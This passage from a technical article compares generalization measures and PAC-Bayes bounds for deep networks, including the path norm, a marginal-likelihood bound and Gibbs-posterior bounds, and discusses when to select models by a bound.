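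The path norm, one of the better performers in the earlier studies, did badly. For a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST with gradient descent, it started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. Cutting Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 100,000. The test-error curves barely changed. In another experiment, as the share of wrong labels increased, the path norm fell at one learning rate and rose at another.

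Zhang and Louis compared measures by taking pairs of runs with test errors within one point of each other and recording the typical factor by which each measure differed between the two runs. The table gives the median of this factor over two datasets and three architectures.

| Measure | Typical factor between runs with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise scaled to weight size | 1.1 |
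| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Standard PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

If two equally good networks typically have path norms that differ by a factor of 2.9, a developer should not read much into a difference of that size. However, the score doesn't show how much a measure changes when the test error does. The parameter count, for example, gets a perfect score because it is constant within each architecture, but it is useless for choosing between two trained copies of one design. Zhang and Louis agree that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

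One of Zhang and Louis's tests partly isolates the cause. Some networks give the same predictions when all their weights are multiplied by the same positive number. For these networks, Zhang and Louis prove that a training run with a fixed learning rate has an equivalent run whose learning rate grows exponentially. The two runs make identical predictions at every step, but the weights in one become much larger. In a small network on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude across a family of such runs, while the test error stayed near 10%.

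With the architecture and training fixed, the standard PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were far apart. Zhang and Louis raise a related problem with the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed flat, and the bound followed the training error of the compressed network. This doesn't invalidate the bounds, but it means they rank models mostly by training error.

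### A bound that ignores the trained weights

The measure that passed most of the audit does not use the trained weights at all. Valle-Pérez and Louis start from the prior that an architecture implies: draw random weights, and see which function the network computes. Let P be the probability that a function drawn this way labels all n training examples correctly. Statisticians call P the marginal likelihood of the data. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the draw of the function, the population error ε satisfies

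−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

The term ln(1/P) acts as the description length. Suppose n is 10,000 and both failure probabilities are 0.05. An architecture that gave every possible labelling the same chance would have P = 2^(−10,000), and the bound would be 50.1%, no better than guessing. To certify 10%, P has to be about 10^(−451), which is 10^2,559 times as large as under the uniform prior. Real architectures get low bounds on real data because random weights are more likely to produce the kind of function that fits such data.

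Because nobody can estimate P by drawing random networks until one fits, Valle-Pérez and Louis use the fact that a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose marginal likelihood can be approximated. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, their bound was non-vacuous and followed the test error as the data became harder, the training set grew and the architecture changed, including switches between average and max pooling (two ways of summarising neighbouring pixels).

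Zhang and Louis ran tests on scrambled MNIST images. Applying one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image leaves the task unchanged for a fully connected network, whose architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, but makes it harder for a convolutional network. Shuffling the training and test images independently destroys the task for both.

| Pixels | Fully connected: test error | Bound | ResNet-50: test error | Bound |
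|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 3% | 14.2% | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| Same shuffle everywhere | about 3% | 14.2% | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| Independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The bound is at least four times the test error in the first row, but the architecture with the lower bound also has the lower test error in all three rows. The ResNet-50 has the lower test error on ordinary images and the higher after the common shuffle, and the ranking by bound reverses too. In the same experiments, the path norm of the ResNet-50 ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the training choices.

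The formula is this robust because it contains the data and the architecture but nothing about training, so the optimiser and learning rate can't affect it. It also gives two networks of the same design the same value, however they were trained. It does not account for width, or for any benefit that a real network gets from learning features that its infinitely wide version cannot learn. Strictly, it applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, not to the network that gradient descent returned, and the Gaussian-process calculation is an approximation. Developers can therefore use it to choose an architecture but not a training recipe, and its value for a deployed network is a prediction of test error, not a certified bound.

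### Building a ranking measure into a valid bound

Most of the measures in the correlation studies come without a guarantee. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, prove a bound that accepts any measure the user likes. Call the measure μ. The posterior gives each network h a probability proportional to e^(−μ(h)), so networks with a low μ are more likely. The developers draw one network h from this posterior, and another, h′, from a uniform prior over a bounded set of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

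kl(training error of h, population error of h) ≤ ( μ(h′) − μ(h) + ln(8√n/δ²) ) / n

The last term is only about 14 nats for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, so nearly all of the complexity is the difference in μ between a random network and the chosen one. Developers can compute this difference.

The bound's complexity term depends on the difference in μ between h′, a network drawn from the prior, and the network drawn from the posterior. If μ is the same for every network, the term is negligible, but the posterior returns random networks. If μ strongly favours accurate networks, the difference is large. Suppose μ is n times the training loss, measured with the rescaled cross-entropy that Viallard and colleagues use. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 0.54, and a perfect one has a loss near zero, so the bound for a network with no training mistakes would be about 42%. In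 their experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the bound was tight when they used half the data to build the prior, because h′ was then accurate too.

When Viallard and colleagues used norms for μ, the average bounds were all 100%, and adding a norm to the training loss did not tighten them. They take this as evidence against the correlation studies, since rescaling the weights of such networks changes the norm but not the predictions. They did much better with a learned measure, a second neural network trained to predict the generalisation gap from the weights. Its bounds were tight without a data-dependent prior.

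This last result probably isn't a valid certificate. The theorem needs an exact draw from the posterior, but the experiments approximated one by running ten epochs of noisy gradient descent from an already trained network, which may never get far from that starting point. A tight bound requires the learned μ to differ little between an accurate network and a random one. The true posterior is then close to the uniform prior, so an exact draw would almost always be a bad network. Picard-Weibel and colleagues similarly concluded that a low bound needs a prior that already gives accurate networks enough probability.

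There is little evidence on larger pretrained models. In *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking* (2025), Huang, Yu and Zhang tested versions of CLIP and EfficientNet, an image classifier, and reported that most theoretical estimates did not correlate with their measurements. Their metric combines error rates with performance on noisy images and unseen classes, so there was little reason to expect a bound on ordinary test error to match it.

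### When to select by a bound

If the certificates hold for all the candidates at once, choosing the network with the lowest certificate limits how much worse it can be than the best candidate. Its population loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most the best candidate's slack, which is the gap between that candidate's certificate and its population loss. This is because the chosen network's loss is no higher than its own certificate, which is no higher than the best candidate's certificate.

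In the running example, if the best candidate had a true error of 2.5% and a certificate of 6.6%, developers choosing by certificate could end up with a network at 6.6% error, 4.1 points worse. If they instead used 10,000 held-out examples to choose among 20 networks, the Chernoff bound would guarantee, with 95% confidence, a choice within about 1.1 points of the best, and the loss would usually be much smaller.

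Choosing a model by its bound is riskiest when the candidates have different complexity penalties. Among compressed networks with files of equal length, the one with the lowest training error has the lowest bound. If the lengths differ, a network with a training error half a percentage point higher can still have the lower bound because its file is 600 bits shorter, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a lower test error from it. The 2019 results are a rough guide to what to expect from measures with no guarantee. The best measure ranked about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, and the spectral-norm bound about three-quarters.

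Choosing models by a bound is most defensible when held-out labels are too scarce to separate the candidates and the candidates differ in a way that the bound is known to track, such as architecture for the marginal-likelihood bound. Developers who have some labels can first check that the bound tracks the difference by ranking a few candidates by both the bound and held-out error. Using certificates as a filter is also sound. If a product must have an error below 10%, developers can reject every network without a certificate that low and choose among the rest by held-out error, without relying on the order of the certificates.
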